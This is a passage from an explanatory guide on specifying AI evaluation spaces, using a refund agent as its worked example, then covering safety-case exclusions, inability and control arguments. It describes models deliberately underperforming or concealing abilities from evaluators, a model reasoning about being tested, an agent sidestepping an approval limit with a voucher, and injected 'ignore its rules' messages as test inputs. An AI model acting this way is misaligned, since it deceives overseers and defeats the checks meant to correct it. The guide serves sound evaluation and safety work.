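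Even for a single use, Khlaaf's sample lists produce roughly 2,000 combinations of human role, protected characteristic and asset. The lists help an evaluator find hazards, but she still has to set limits and weights for the features in her own space. No category specifically covers an agent's tools and permissions, an omission that matters more now than in early 2023.

Later proposals cover agents more directly. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "operational envelope" with five parts: the actions an agent may take, the subject areas it may reason about, the safety rules that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes authorisation in the ODD as well as physical conditions. For example, a hospital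 robot may be able to cross a crowded corridor, but the corridor is outside its ODD during hours when hospital policy forbids crossing. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an ODD for ships that also covers human operators and fallbacks. The refund agent's conditions should likewise include the manager and what happens if the manager doesn't answer.

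Evaluators can also measure coverage against an ODD. Nobody can list every situation that a military command system might face, so evaluators can't calculate what share of them they have tested. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests sampling from a declared space and claiming coverage of only that space.

### Four ways to write down a set

An evaluator can describe each part of the space in at least four ways, and one specification can use all of them.

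| Form | Example for the refund agent | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite list | Approval is absent, pending, refused or granted | Readers can check every item | Practical only for a small number of items |
| Rule that generates cases | For every spending limit, one case at the limit and one just above | Produces new cases when the limits change | Finds only the kinds of case its author thought of |
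| Set of constraints | Messages in English about orders of up to $2,000 | Describes a very large space in one line | Doesn't supply any cases to run |
| Distribution from usage logs | Past messages, in the proportions customers sent them | Gives realistic wording and weights | Contains few rare events and no new forms of misuse |

Tuan and Sanyal use rules to generate cases from a machine-readable description of an industry's concepts and regulations. For each regulation, they generate at least one case in which the agent should apply it and one in which the agent should detect a breach. If a regulation has a numerical threshold, such as $10,000 in US anti-money-laundering law, they also generate cases just above and just below it.

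In a pilot across four industries, this method covered 48.3% of regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for generating cases from invented customer personas. Its advantage over prompting a language model for test cases was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the pilot gives little reason to prefer it to prompting on coverage alone. However, a written rule lets readers see where the cases came from.

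*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) expresses constraints as short statements that each compare an attribute with a value, such as "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". Readers also need to know how to treat attributes the constraints don't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only what they list, from permissive ones, which include everything they don't exclude.

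*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) combines restrictive and permissive definitions. An attribute the specification doesn't mention is outside the domain, but mentioning one includes all its subtypes unless the text restricts them. Under this rule, a refund specification that mentioned "attachments" without listing types would include voice recordings, and one that never mentioned attachments would include none. The evaluator should state which rule she is using, because under a permissive definition, an absence claim covers every tool and file type she forgot to exclude.

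### The claim and the subject

The claim sentence comes first because it determines what the other entries have to contain. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) discusses two works that claim their agents generalise across household tasks but evaluate them in fundamentally different contexts. The survey suggests more specific labels, such as "object manipulation, indoors" or "household navigation", which would show readers that the claims are not comparable.

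The refund agent needs two claims:

- Claim A: in the situations listed, the agent never brings the refunds on an order to more than $200 unless the approvals system already holds a manager's approval for that total.
- Claim B: under the weights listed, the agent pays at least 95% of the refunds it may pay.

Claim A is an absence claim and Claim B is a rate claim. The specification includes "on an order" so that the agent can't pass the test by splitting a $300 refund into two payments. It requires an approval that "the approvals system already holds", so a customer's word that a manager agreed is not enough. For Claim B, the agent may pay a refund if the total refunded on the order would be $200 or less, or if it can see a manager's approval for that total.

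The evaluator then identifies the system under test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity from the context in which it operates. The identity includes the system's name, version and any fine-tuning. The context includes how the evaluator accesses the system, its settings and tools, and any limits on tokens or queries.

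A finite list of versions is the best form here, and it will often have just one entry. A constraint such as "version 3.2 or later" would extend the claim to models that don't exist yet. A rule such as "any version with the same model, instructions and tools" is safer, if someone checks each new version against it. Evaluators can use logs to find out which versions customers are using, but not to decide which ones the claim should cover.

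### Inputs, tools and permissions

The evaluator next lists the input factors and their ranges. The amount, message and attachment in the customer's request seem likely to matter.

The amount could be anything from one cent to $2,000, so she divides it into four ranges and uses a rule to pick test amounts at both ends of each range. This guarantees cases at $200.00 and $200.01. She defines the amount as what the order's refunds would total if the agent paid, because the policy limits that total.

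She can take messages from the logs, which contain plenty of plain requests and some angry ones. The logs probably contain few messages that tell the agent to ignore its rules, so she adds these from a list of known attacks. She can use a finite list for attachments because the shop's software recognises only certain file types.

She then describes the environment, which has to cover the possible states of each tool as well as the tools themselves. For example, the approvals service might answer immediately, answer only on the second try, return an error or return a blank reply. Engineers can supply a finite list of these states, and logs can show how often each one occurs. The order's existing refunds and the approval record are also part of the environment, since the agent can look them up.

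The specification needs a separate entry for permissions that distinguishes what the agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do. In this example, the payment tool accepts any amount the agent enters. If the tool rejected unapproved payments that brought an order's total above $200, Claim A could be true however badly the model behaved, and the evaluation would mainly test the payment software.

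The space now has six factors with four levels each, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. Constraints cover everything else by requiring each conversation to be in English, involve one customer and have at most 20 messages.

### Behaviours, including "other"

A rule such as "don't overpay" leaves scorers to decide what counts as overpaying. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) describes how to turn such rules into questions that scorers can answer.

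An ontology, in this sense, is a machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. The method uses one for the subject matter and another, which stays the same across evaluations, for the evaluation process. It has six steps:

1. Domain experts describe the subject matter. The team also states who will use the system, how they will use it and what is out of scope.
2. The team declares what counts as acceptable behaviour.
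3. The team derives test situations from these descriptions.
4. The evaluators run the tests.
5. Experts judge the responses.
6. The team reports coverage and performance as separate figures.

The worked example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. The team starts from an existing infectious disease ontology with more than 800 classes and adds facts about a real outbreak in 2019. The requirement that the chatbot must not increase the risk of transmission is too vague to score, so the team breaks it down into acceptance criteria, such as "when vaccination status is unknown, the response must ask". When a user asks whether it is safe to take the bus, the chatbot says yes without asking about vaccination, so it fails this criterion. Scorers can also answer "cannot be determined" when the evidence is insufficient.

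Coverage in this method is the total weight of the criteria that experts have judged, divided by the total weight of the criteria that apply. The weights reflect how much harm a failure could do. If three criteria have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the experts have judged the first two, coverage is 4/5, or 80%.

This figure can easily be misread. A criterion counts as covered once it has one recorded verdict, even if that verdict is "cannot be determined". If the refund agent's only criterion were that it must not exceed the limit without approval, one conversation would give 100% coverage while leaving thousands of cells untested. Hollek and colleagues' 62% coverage figure for the chatbot is also hypothetical, and they don't present a trial of the method.

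The method's software also discards impossible situations before experts spend time on them. For example, it would discard a situation in which a person is immune to measles despite being unvaccinated and never exposed to it. This is sensible if the situation describes facts about the world, but a worried user could type that description, and the chatbot would have to respond. An evaluator should therefore apply such checks to facts and not to what users say.

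For the refund agent, the evaluator writes a finite list of behaviours, with "other" as the last entry. A program can find payments over the limit by applying a rule to the payment records, which is more reliable than searching the agent's messages. Logs from an earlier trial can suggest behaviours she wouldn't have thought of. She also distinguishes paying without approval from paying without confirming approval, which are easy to confuse. If the approvals service returns an error and the agent pays anyway, it hasn't broken Claim A as long as a manager had in fact approved the refund, but it complied only by luck and might also pay when there is no approval.

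### Weights and scenario generators

Claim A is an absence claim, so it needs no weights. Claim B's weights should match how often each situation occurs. Hollek and colleagues' weights depend on the harm a failure could do, so they would not give a success rate customers could expect.

Much as before, the evaluator could list a weight for every cell, calculate the weights by rule, set limits on them and report a range of results, or estimate them from logs. A full list is impractical here because 3,072 cells remain after she excludes one attachment type, so she would need 3,071 separate figures (the last follows because the weights add up to 1). If the six factors were independent, she would need only 17 figures, because she could multiply the shares for each factor to get the weights.

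But the factors are not independent, because managers rarely receive requests to approve refunds below $200. Suppose 15% of conversations involve a total above $200, and a manager has approved 30% of those refunds but only 1% of the others. Approved refunds above $200 then make up 15% × 30% = 4.5% of conversations. Approvals of any size make up 5.35% of conversations, so multiplying the separate shares would give 15% × 5.35% = 0.8%, less than a fifth of the true figure.

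Wiesbrock's method addresses this problem for much larger spaces. The evaluator specifies the share for each feature and describes the dependencies as functions, and algorithms work out the full distribution. For the refund agent, the evaluator only needs to give separate approval shares for totals above and below $200, which adds three figures.

The evaluator can then build a scenario generator, which produces test situations at random according to the weights. In the refund example, it picks a level for each factor, chooses an exact amount and has another language model write the customer's message. Duffey (2026) argues in *Admissibility Alignment* that all results are conditional on the declared generator. He lists four kinds of generator: simulators with fixed rules, models learned from past data, mixtures of real logs and invented cases, and collections of hostile scenarios. For any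 of them, he wants evaluators to report what the generator simplifies, how they checked it against reality and how much the results change when its settings change. The model that writes the refund messages might make every customer fluent and polite, so the evaluator should compare its messages with real ones.

A simulation by Duffey shows how much can depend on one setting. Two decision rules each run for 20 steps in an environment with a 2% chance per step of turning permanently bad. The aggressive rule earns 1.2 points per step in good conditions, and the cautious rule earns 1.0. Both lose 2 points per step in bad conditions, and the aggressive rule also loses 10 points when conditions change. Their average scores are almost equal, at 8.8 and 8.9, but the aggressive rule ends at or below −40, which Duffey counts as a violation, in 7.8% of runs, and the cautious rule in 2.0%.

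The aggressive rule falls to −40 or lower only if conditions turn bad within the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If the generator had used a 1% chance per step instead of 2%, the same rule's violation rate would have roughly halved to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

Duffey also separates finding failures from estimating how common they are. The evaluator can fill a test run with hostile messages to find what breaks the agent, but she should calculate Claim B's rate using the declared weights.

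### Exclusions and the period covered

The shop's software can't receive voice recordings, so the evaluator excludes them. This removes 4⁵ = 1,024 cells and leaves 3,072. She writes the exclusion as a constraint, along with the reason for it and the event that would end it, so that others can challenge it. She also adopts the restrictive rule, under which anything the specification doesn't mention is outside the claim.

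A list of dates is a simple way to state the period covered, but it is not enough, because the developer could change the agent the day after testing. She therefore adds a rule that the claims lapse if the model, its instructions, its tools or the refund limit changes. A monthly check of the logs can also show whether customer behavior still matches the weights.

### The finished specification

The shares in the first table are invented, but they stand for estimates from a three-month pilot.

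| Factor | Levels and their share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| *x*₁: total refunds on the order if the agent pays | $0.01–$150 (70%); $150.01–$200 (15%); $200.01–$250 (5%); $250.01–$2,000 (10%) |
| *x*₂: earlier refunds on the order | None (90%); about half the total, by the agent in this conversation (2%); about half, by the agent in an earlier conversation (5%); about half, by staff (3%) |
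| *x*₃: approval on record | Total of $200 or less: none (97%), pending (1%), refused (1%), granted (1%). Total above $200: none (40%), pending (20%), refused (10%), granted (30%) |
| *x*₄: customer's message | Plain request (88%); repeated demands (10%); statement that a manager has agreed (1.5%); text telling the agent to ignore its rules (0.5%) |
| *x*₅: attachment | None (55%); photo (35%); PDF (10%); voice recording (excluded) |
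| *x*₆: approvals service | Answers at once (97%); answers on the second try (2%); returns an error every time (0.5%); returns a blank reply (0.5%) |

| Entry | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Claims | Claims A and B, as worded above |
| Subject | Support agent 3.2 with its September 2026 model, instruction set 14 and default settings; at most 40 tool calls per conversation |
| Tools and permissions | Can read orders and approvals, request approval, message customers and staff, issue vouchers and pay any amount. May not pay above the limit without approval |
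| Other limits | English; one customer; at most 20 messages; orders of up to $2,000 |
| Test cases | Amounts at both ends of each range and at random between them; messages adapted from pilot logs and a list of known attacks |
| Behaviours (record all that occur) | Pays, with the total at $200 or less; pays above $200 after seeing an approval; pays above $200 with an approval on record that it has not seen; pays above $200 with no approval on record; asks for approval or passes the case to staff; turns the request down; other, with a description |
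| If the records are incomplete | Score as "cannot be determined" |
| Weights | The shares above, treating the factors as independent except for *x*₁ and *x*₃; used for Claim B only |
| Exclusions | Voice recordings, because the software can't receive them; review if that changes. Anything not mentioned is outside the claims |
| Period | 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, or until the model, instructions, tools or refund limit changes |

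Half the cells have totals above $200, and three-quarters of those have no approval on record. Paying what the customer asks for would therefore violate Claim A in 1,152 of the 3,072 cells. The agent could also violate it in other cells by paying more than the customer asks for.

In one of these 1,152 cells, a customer bought headphones for $240, and staff refunded $120 last week. The customer now asks for the other $120, attaches a photo and writes that a manager has agreed. The approval is pending, and the approvals service returns a blank reply. The agent should ask staff for help. If it pays the $120, total refunds reach $240 and the agent violates Claim A, although neither payment was above the limit.

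How many cells to test, and how many times to test each, depends on the budget and the claim. A documentation template can list the same entries in a different order.

### Common faults

An evaluator can follow every step and still write a poor specification. Suppose she had recorded only the size of the current request and not earlier refunds. The second half of the headphone refund would then be in the same cell as an ordinary request for $120, although only the ordinary request should be paid. A scoring program that compared each payment with $200 would mark both as safe. More runs wouldn't help, because the factors are too coarse to distinguish the two cases.

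A specification can easily miss the distinction between names with accent marks and names without them. Tuan and Sanyal describe a real case in which a Vietnamese bank was trying out an agent that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a faulty rule removed the accent marks from Vietnamese names. It could have passed a test whose specification had only two levels, "on the list" and "not on the list", if all the test names had plain spellings.

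A missing tool state is harder to notice because the test environment usually works. If the evaluator had left out *x*₆ and tested only with a working approvals service, she would have had 768 cells, and the agent might have passed in all of them. Suppose the agent treats a blank reply as approval. In the table, 15% of conversations involve totals above $200, 70% of those have no approval, and the service returns a blank reply 0.5% of the time. In a shop with 50,000 conversations a month, the agent would make about 26 unauthorised payments each month.

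If the behaviour list has no "other" category, scorers may also have to put a surprising action in the wrong one. Suppose an agent can't get approval for an $800 refund and sends the customer an $800 gift voucher instead. If scorers can choose only between "pays", "asks for approval" and "turns the request down", they will probably pick the last one, and the agent will look cautious in the report. If the list includes "other", somebody has to describe what happened. Claim A is still true, since a voucher is not a refund, but the shop would want to know about the voucher. The evaluator should report it under the current specification and add it to the behaviour list in the next one. If she rewrites the claim after seeing the results, she loses the benefit of having declared it first.

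Copying the weights for each type of input from an old product can produce a wrong overall rate even when every test result is correct. Wiesbrock describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could get this figure by reweighting the results to match that ratio.

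The refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose that, of the refunds it may pay, it pays 98% of those up to $200 but only 80% of those above. Under the weights in the table, about 5% of the refunds it may pay are above $200, so it pays about 97% overall and Claim B holds. The company then opens a laptop shop and copies the specification. At the laptop shop, 25% of the refunds the agent may pay are above $200, so the true rate is 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 80% = 93.5%. Claim B is false for the laptop shop, although the agent handles each kind of refund as well as before.

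## Justifying what is left out

The evaluator of the refund agent excluded voice recordings because the shop's software can't receive them. Anyone can check this by trying to send one, but most exclusions are harder to defend.

An evaluator can leave a case out of her claim, so that her result doesn't cover it, or leave it out of her tests only. The second choice requires an argument about what would have happened if she had tested it. The specification should state which she has done, because a reason can be good enough for one but not the other.

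### Five grounds for an exclusion

One reason to leave out a case is that the measures around the AI system prevent it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this a control argument: the system can't cause the harm, given those measures. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting.) The supporting evidence is an inspection of the measures and a red team's failed attempts to get past them. The exclusion fails if somebody finds a way around the measures or changes the configuration, or if the measures never worked, as happened with the test networks that turned out to be open to the internet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also assumes, in its example, that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities and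 that nobody will steal its weights. A thief could run the model on his own computers, where a filter on the developer's website wouldn't apply.

Evaluators also exclude cases because usage logs from the same product and the same kind of customer show that they are rare. This is a good reason if the claim is about a rate. If the excluded cases make up a share ε of use, and the behaviour occurs at rate *p* in the rest, the overall rate lies between (1 − ε)*p* and (1 − ε)*p* + ε. Leaving out 0.1% of conversations can therefore change the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Rarity doesn't justify an exclusion from an absence claim, because a single case can make that claim false. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for rare inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically. Such inputs may be too rare to appear in an evaluation but still appear in deployment. Attackers also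 look for rare inputs.

An evaluator may leave out a case because it needs more skill or money than the stated adversary has. Clymer and colleagues say that to support this, a developer has to identify the likely attackers and assess their resources and motivation. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sort attackers into tiers that range from non-technical novices to well-resourced states. The exclusion fails if someone publishes a tool that does the difficult part. It can also fail if the model itself supplies the missing skill. Goemans and colleagues ask whether a model can raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier. If it can, an evaluator who left out apprentice-level attacks because her adversary was a novice has left out the harm she was supposed to look for.

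Sometimes a case can be left out because the claim doesn't concern it, and the wording of the claim is enough to show this. Goemans and colleagues limit their argument to cyber risk and mark the wider claim, that the system is safe overall, as out of scope. They also warn that several risks, each acceptable alone, may add up to an unacceptable one. An argument limited this way is still a poor basis for a decision that depends on the missing part if nobody else has examined that part.

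Finally, a case may be too dangerous to test. For example, nobody should help a model make a real biological weapon to find out whether it can. The danger is a reason to leave the case out of the tests, but rarely out of the claim, because that case is usually the reason for the evaluation. The evidence then has to come from safer tasks, along with a reason to think that their results apply to the dangerous case. The exclusion is no longer justified if the safer tasks turn out to be a poor guide, or if someone finds a safe way to test the dangerous case itself.

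### The inability argument, premise by premise

A control argument depends on the system's restrictions and leaves open what the system could do without them. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every safeguard or published the weights. Clymer and colleagues compare a control argument to saying that a robber won't steal a diamond because he is in jail, and an inability argument to saying that he won't because he is an infant.

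The argument has six premises. Four of them are about possibility, and the other two report what people did and observed.

| Premise | Type | How it could be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A red team has identified strategies for causing the harm with an unrestricted system | Record | The team didn't do the work it reported |
| 2. A system that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out those strategies | Possibility | A strategy can succeed without the skill that the proxy tests |
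| 3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Record | The scoring was wrong |
| 4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability to do the proxy tasks | Possibility | The training data were too few or too uniform, or the training went wrong |
| 5. The system will remain unable while it learns, or while people modify it, during deployment | Possibility | It picks up missing knowledge from its users, or someone trains it further |
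| 6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with users and the system itself | Possibility | A user or the system finds a strategy that the team missed |

Clymer and colleagues word the third premise more strongly, as "unable", but that wording already relies on the fourth premise. Premises 2, 4 and 6 match the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart call proxy validity, elicitation and threat coverage. Premise 5 extends the claim over time. A system that can't help make a biological weapon on the day of release might learn the missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The developer can watch for this and withdraw the system, but only while the weights are secure. The developer can also forecast later abilities, for instance from how ability has grown with the computing power used in training.

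For premise 4, Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which people do the proxy task themselves and the developer trains the model on their examples. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successes, so a model that never happens to succeed never gets a reward, and its failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Supervised fine-tuning can also miss an ability, because the model may be able to do the task by a method that the examples don't contain, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. They say that the assumptions behind the technique are not well understood.

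On premise 6, they concede that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies, so they ask only for a team that is "sufficiently competitive" and want a margin of safety to allow for what it misses. Evaluators measure this margin by testing easier versions of each task and finding the gap between the hardest version the system can do and the dangerous task itself. If the gap is wide, a modest improvement in scaffolding won't close it. But even a wide gap gives little assurance if the task is a poor proxy for the harm.

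They rate arguments based on dangerous capability tests as strong at best, but weak in scalability. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as making money and copying itself on the internet. In that case, no one could honestly argue that the system is safe because it lacks such abilities.

### What has happened to the argument since

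*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers were then relying mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems couldn't cause catastrophic harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a safety case of this kind, but did not claim that it would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems.

Goemans and colleagues worked out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. They break the top claim into smaller ones until test results can support them, and attach "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. Wherever they divide a claim, they add another claim that the parts are complete. They note in the template that some of these completeness claims have no evidence behind them, so a reviewer who disagrees can see which claims to dispute. One of these is that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance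 are the only important ways to underestimate a model.

Their template also proposes a shortcut that would make the space much smaller, which is to test at least the "easiest" routes to harm, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. The reasoning is that a system that can't manage these is unlikely to be dangerous through other routes. This works only if the routes that are easiest for a person are also easiest for a model. A model might fail at a simple attack that involves clicking through a website but succeed at an advanced one that consists entirely of code.

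*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a checklist of defeaters for inability arguments about cyber misuse. One is circularity, for example when an evaluation's designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability it tests. An evaluator makes this mistake if she gives a model no tools because she assumes models can't use them. The checklist also suggests lowering confidence if a similar method has missed a capability elsewhere, and including at least one threat not discussed in the literature.

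Some versions of the argument use evidence that a system won't do something to claim that it can't. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes an example system that is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", and pairs this with the claim that safety training makes it refuse in tested scenarios. Those refusals don't support a claim about every possible modification, because someone who modifies the system can train it to stop refusing.

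By August 2026, one group saw strong reasons to remove the inability branch from its safety case altogether. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a Google DeepMind safety case that had relied on inability. According to the paper, many of the defeaters would be "fatal for an inability argument alone", but they matter less in the new version, which relies mainly on control measures. One defeater, rated high and left open, is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed system an ability to act stealthily that the evaluated model lacked.

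Clymer and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would move from inability arguments to control arguments as systems grew more capable. Developers who do so must still justify what they exclude. They now have to show that the system blocks the dangerous cases, and a red team testing the block can miss strategies just as it could before.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

Voudouris and colleagues suggest estimating abilities that are too dangerous to test by measuring the success curve for harmless tasks and extending it to the dangerous task. This approach follows from their view of capabilities as dispositions. Engineers can estimate the strength of a material in the same way, by measuring how it behaves within a safe range and inferring the rest instead of loading it until it fails.

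Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with ten steps. She tests it on harmless procedures, and it succeeds on 88% of those with two steps, 73% with four and 50% with six. The odds of success are about 7.4 to 1, 2.7 to 1 and 1 to 1, so every two extra steps divide the odds by about 2.7. If the pattern continues, the odds at ten steps are about 1 to 7.4, a 12% chance of success.

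To apply this figure to the dangerous procedure, she has to assume that adding steps makes dangerous procedures harder in the same way as harmless ones, that the pattern continues beyond six steps, and that the two kinds of procedure don't differ in anything else that affects success. The last assumption may well be false. The true figure could be well below 12% if the developer removed texts about dangerous chemistry from the training data, or far higher if the dangerous procedure is famous and well documented. According to Voudouris and colleagues, the primary scientific challenge is to find features that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

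She can check some of this safely. She can use her curve to predict a 27% success rate on harmless procedures with eight steps, then test that prediction. She can then try the curve on harmless procedures from another branch of chemistry. If either prediction fails badly, she shouldn't extrapolate. If both succeed, she has some reason to think the number of steps matters in much the same way across subjects, though the dangerous procedure could still be an exception.

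Many proxy tests use a single threshold instead of a curve. Clymer and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can answer more than half of a set of questions related to biological weapons. Such a threshold needs its own justification. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to measure how well people in each tier do on the proxy tasks with only an internet search, so that a score can be translated into practical help. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly.

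### How anyone can know an untested possibility

Scientists often have to judge whether something is possible without being able to try it. For example, epidemiologists may want to know whether a new virus could spread through a city, but they can't release it to find out. Philosophers of scientific modelling have asked what justifies such judgements.

*Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* (Wirling 2022) starts from Sònia Roca-Royes's account, on which we learn what is possible for one thing from what has happened with similar things. Someone buying a young horse, Joey, can know that Joey can jump a 1.3-metre fence because other horses of his breed and size regularly do. The similarity has to be relevant to the question. Clover, a mare, is a good guide to how high Joey can jump, but not to whether Joey, a stallion, can give birth. By the same reasoning, if a model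 with similar training has written a working exploit, an evaluator should keep exploits in her space of possibilities even if the model she is testing hasn't written one.

Similarity is much less useful for justifying leaving a possibility out. The record jump that Wirling cites is 2.47 metres. If no horse like Joey has jumped 2.55 metres, then on this account we should suspend judgement on whether he could, rather than conclude that he can't, because the account explicitly doesn't cover impossibility. If ten similar models have all failed at a task, an eleventh may be less likely to succeed, by ordinary induction, but those failures don't establish that it can't.

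When no similar case exists, scientists can build one, and Wirling argues that a scientific model is such a case. Engineers who want to know whether a water project could disturb the ecosystem of San Francisco Bay can use a scale model. It has to match the bay's salinity, tides and river flows, but not its surface tension. The practice networks that evaluators build for hacking tests are models too. To support a claim about company networks in general, a practice network should have realistic software and defences, and probably also staff who can be tricked. A system that breaks into a good replica could probably break into the real network. We learn much less from a failure, because the replica may lack the route that would have worked.

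To rule out a case, an evaluator usually needs a causal theory of what produces the outcome and what prevents it. Wirling contrasts the similarity account with that of the philosopher Bob Fischer, who holds that a scientific claim about possibility is justified when a justified theory implies it. A theory can also rule things out. For example, we know enough about networks to say, without testing every file, that a computer with no network connection can't send files over the internet. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a large language model can't do, so exclusions based on theory are most convincing when they concern the software and hardware around the model.

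*Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a common complaint about claims that something "might" happen. If "might" means only that current knowledge doesn't rule something out, then the less we know, the more things might happen. The philosopher John Norton objects that this derives possibility from ignorance. The complaint suggests a fair way to treat someone who objects to leaving out a possibility. Saying "it might happen" is enough to show that its absence hasn't been proven, but not enough to make it the top priority for testing. For that, the critic should point to a similar case, a model in which it happens, or a mechanism that would produce it.

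An evaluator who excludes a situation as unreachable should say who can't reach it, because others may be able to. In the book's example from biology, evolution can't get from one viable organism to another by way of a lethal form, so it never reaches some regions of the space of possible genomes. Synthetic biologists can skip the intermediate forms because they build genetic material directly. Similarly, an attacker can start with an odd string of characters that no ordinary conversation would reach.

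### Distinctions the evaluator cannot perceive

Even a case that the evaluator tested may contain a difference that she couldn't see. *What Lies Beyond Perception*, published in October 2026, derives limits on evaluation from this fact. It groups inputs that an agent (an evaluator or the system under test) can't tell apart into cells, which together form the agent's partition. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply to an input depends only on how it perceives that input, so it gives the same reply to any two inputs in the same cell.

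The paper's worked example has an evaluator who marks solutions to a problem. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. Her marking scheme looks only at the final answer, so she perceives ten kinds. She sends each solution to a system and accepts any reply that she can't distinguish from what she sent. Compare three systems:

- One reads both the reasoning and the answer, but always replies with a valid solution that has the same final answer. It passes all 20 times.
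- Another reads only the answer and replies in the same way. It also passes all 20 times, with identical replies.
- A third reads only the answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3. It gives the same reply to both, so it must fail on one of them.

The evaluator can test whether a system draws the distinctions in her marking scheme, but not whether it draws others that she has missed. If she reported that the system reading both parts "can't tell valid reasoning from flawed", she would be wrong, and more runs under the same marking scheme wouldn't reveal the mistake.

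In the theory, a system can hide what it can do by exactly reproducing the behaviour of any agent that is no sharper than itself. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour can't tell the two apart, however sharp she is. The paper concludes that a safety case which argues for inability from behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates. Treating poor performance as a sign of concealment doesn't help. In the example, this would flag the system that misreads an 8, which is weak but hides nothing, and never the one that conceals its reading of the reasoning.

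Evaluators can get round this in some ways. Another observer, such as a marker who reads the reasoning, helps if she can distinguish inputs that all the existing observers confuse. A log that the system can't influence also helps if someone checks it against the system's own account. Evaluators can also change the system. The paper discusses experiments in which researchers added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, perhaps because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. The theorem doesn't cover this method, because a model with different weights is a different agent.

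These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that agents have no memory between tests, which excludes many of the agents people now want to evaluate. Another is that an agent either separates two inputs or doesn't, whereas real perception comes in degrees. The evaluator is guaranteed to catch a missed distinction only if she tests every input, or at least both inputs in the pair that the system confuses. Randomness weakens this guarantee, since a system that replies at random can pass the tests on both inputs up to a quarter of the time. The concealment result shows that a suitable way of replying exists, but not that the model could compute it or would use it. To imitate a particular weaker model, the model would also need information about how that weaker model behaves.

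The theory is also about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for most tasks but not sufficient. A system that can copy its prompt word for word can tell all inputs apart, even if it understands none of them. Most language models can do this, at least with short prompts, so their wrong answers are mostly failures of competence, which the theory does little to explain. Its more useful lesson is that evaluators should list the model's cooperation as an assumption and give evidence for it. The assumption is easy to accept for a small model that shows no sign of reasoning about tests, but much harder to accept for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR observed such reasoning.

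### Possibilities that nobody listed

An evaluator can give a reason for every exclusion she wrote down and still leave out possibilities she never thought of. These unlisted possibilities are the residual of the declared space.

Goemans and colleagues name the residual by dividing cyberattacks into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks, which don't. The two categories cover every attack by definition, but nobody can write a test for an unimagined attack. For novel attacks, the developer therefore has to show that it monitors the system and the wider threat landscape, that it will revise the safety case if something new appears, and that it can take the system offline quickly. The template lists reasons these measures may not work. Harm could arrive faster than the response, developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and monitoring may not catch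 harm from published models in time. Developers also cannot recall a published model, because other people have copies.

Another way to shrink the residual is to have it searched by people who want to find gaps. Safety cases often omit important threats, and reviewers who read only the developer's argument may not notice what is missing. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave, who proposed it after analysing the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

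Evaluators can also estimate how often the residual will occur. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of behavior seen exactly once by the total number of runs. Suppose an evaluator runs a system 2,000 times, on situations drawn at random according to her weights, and sorts its behavior into kinds. If twelve kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that another run will show a kind she hasn't seen is 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%.

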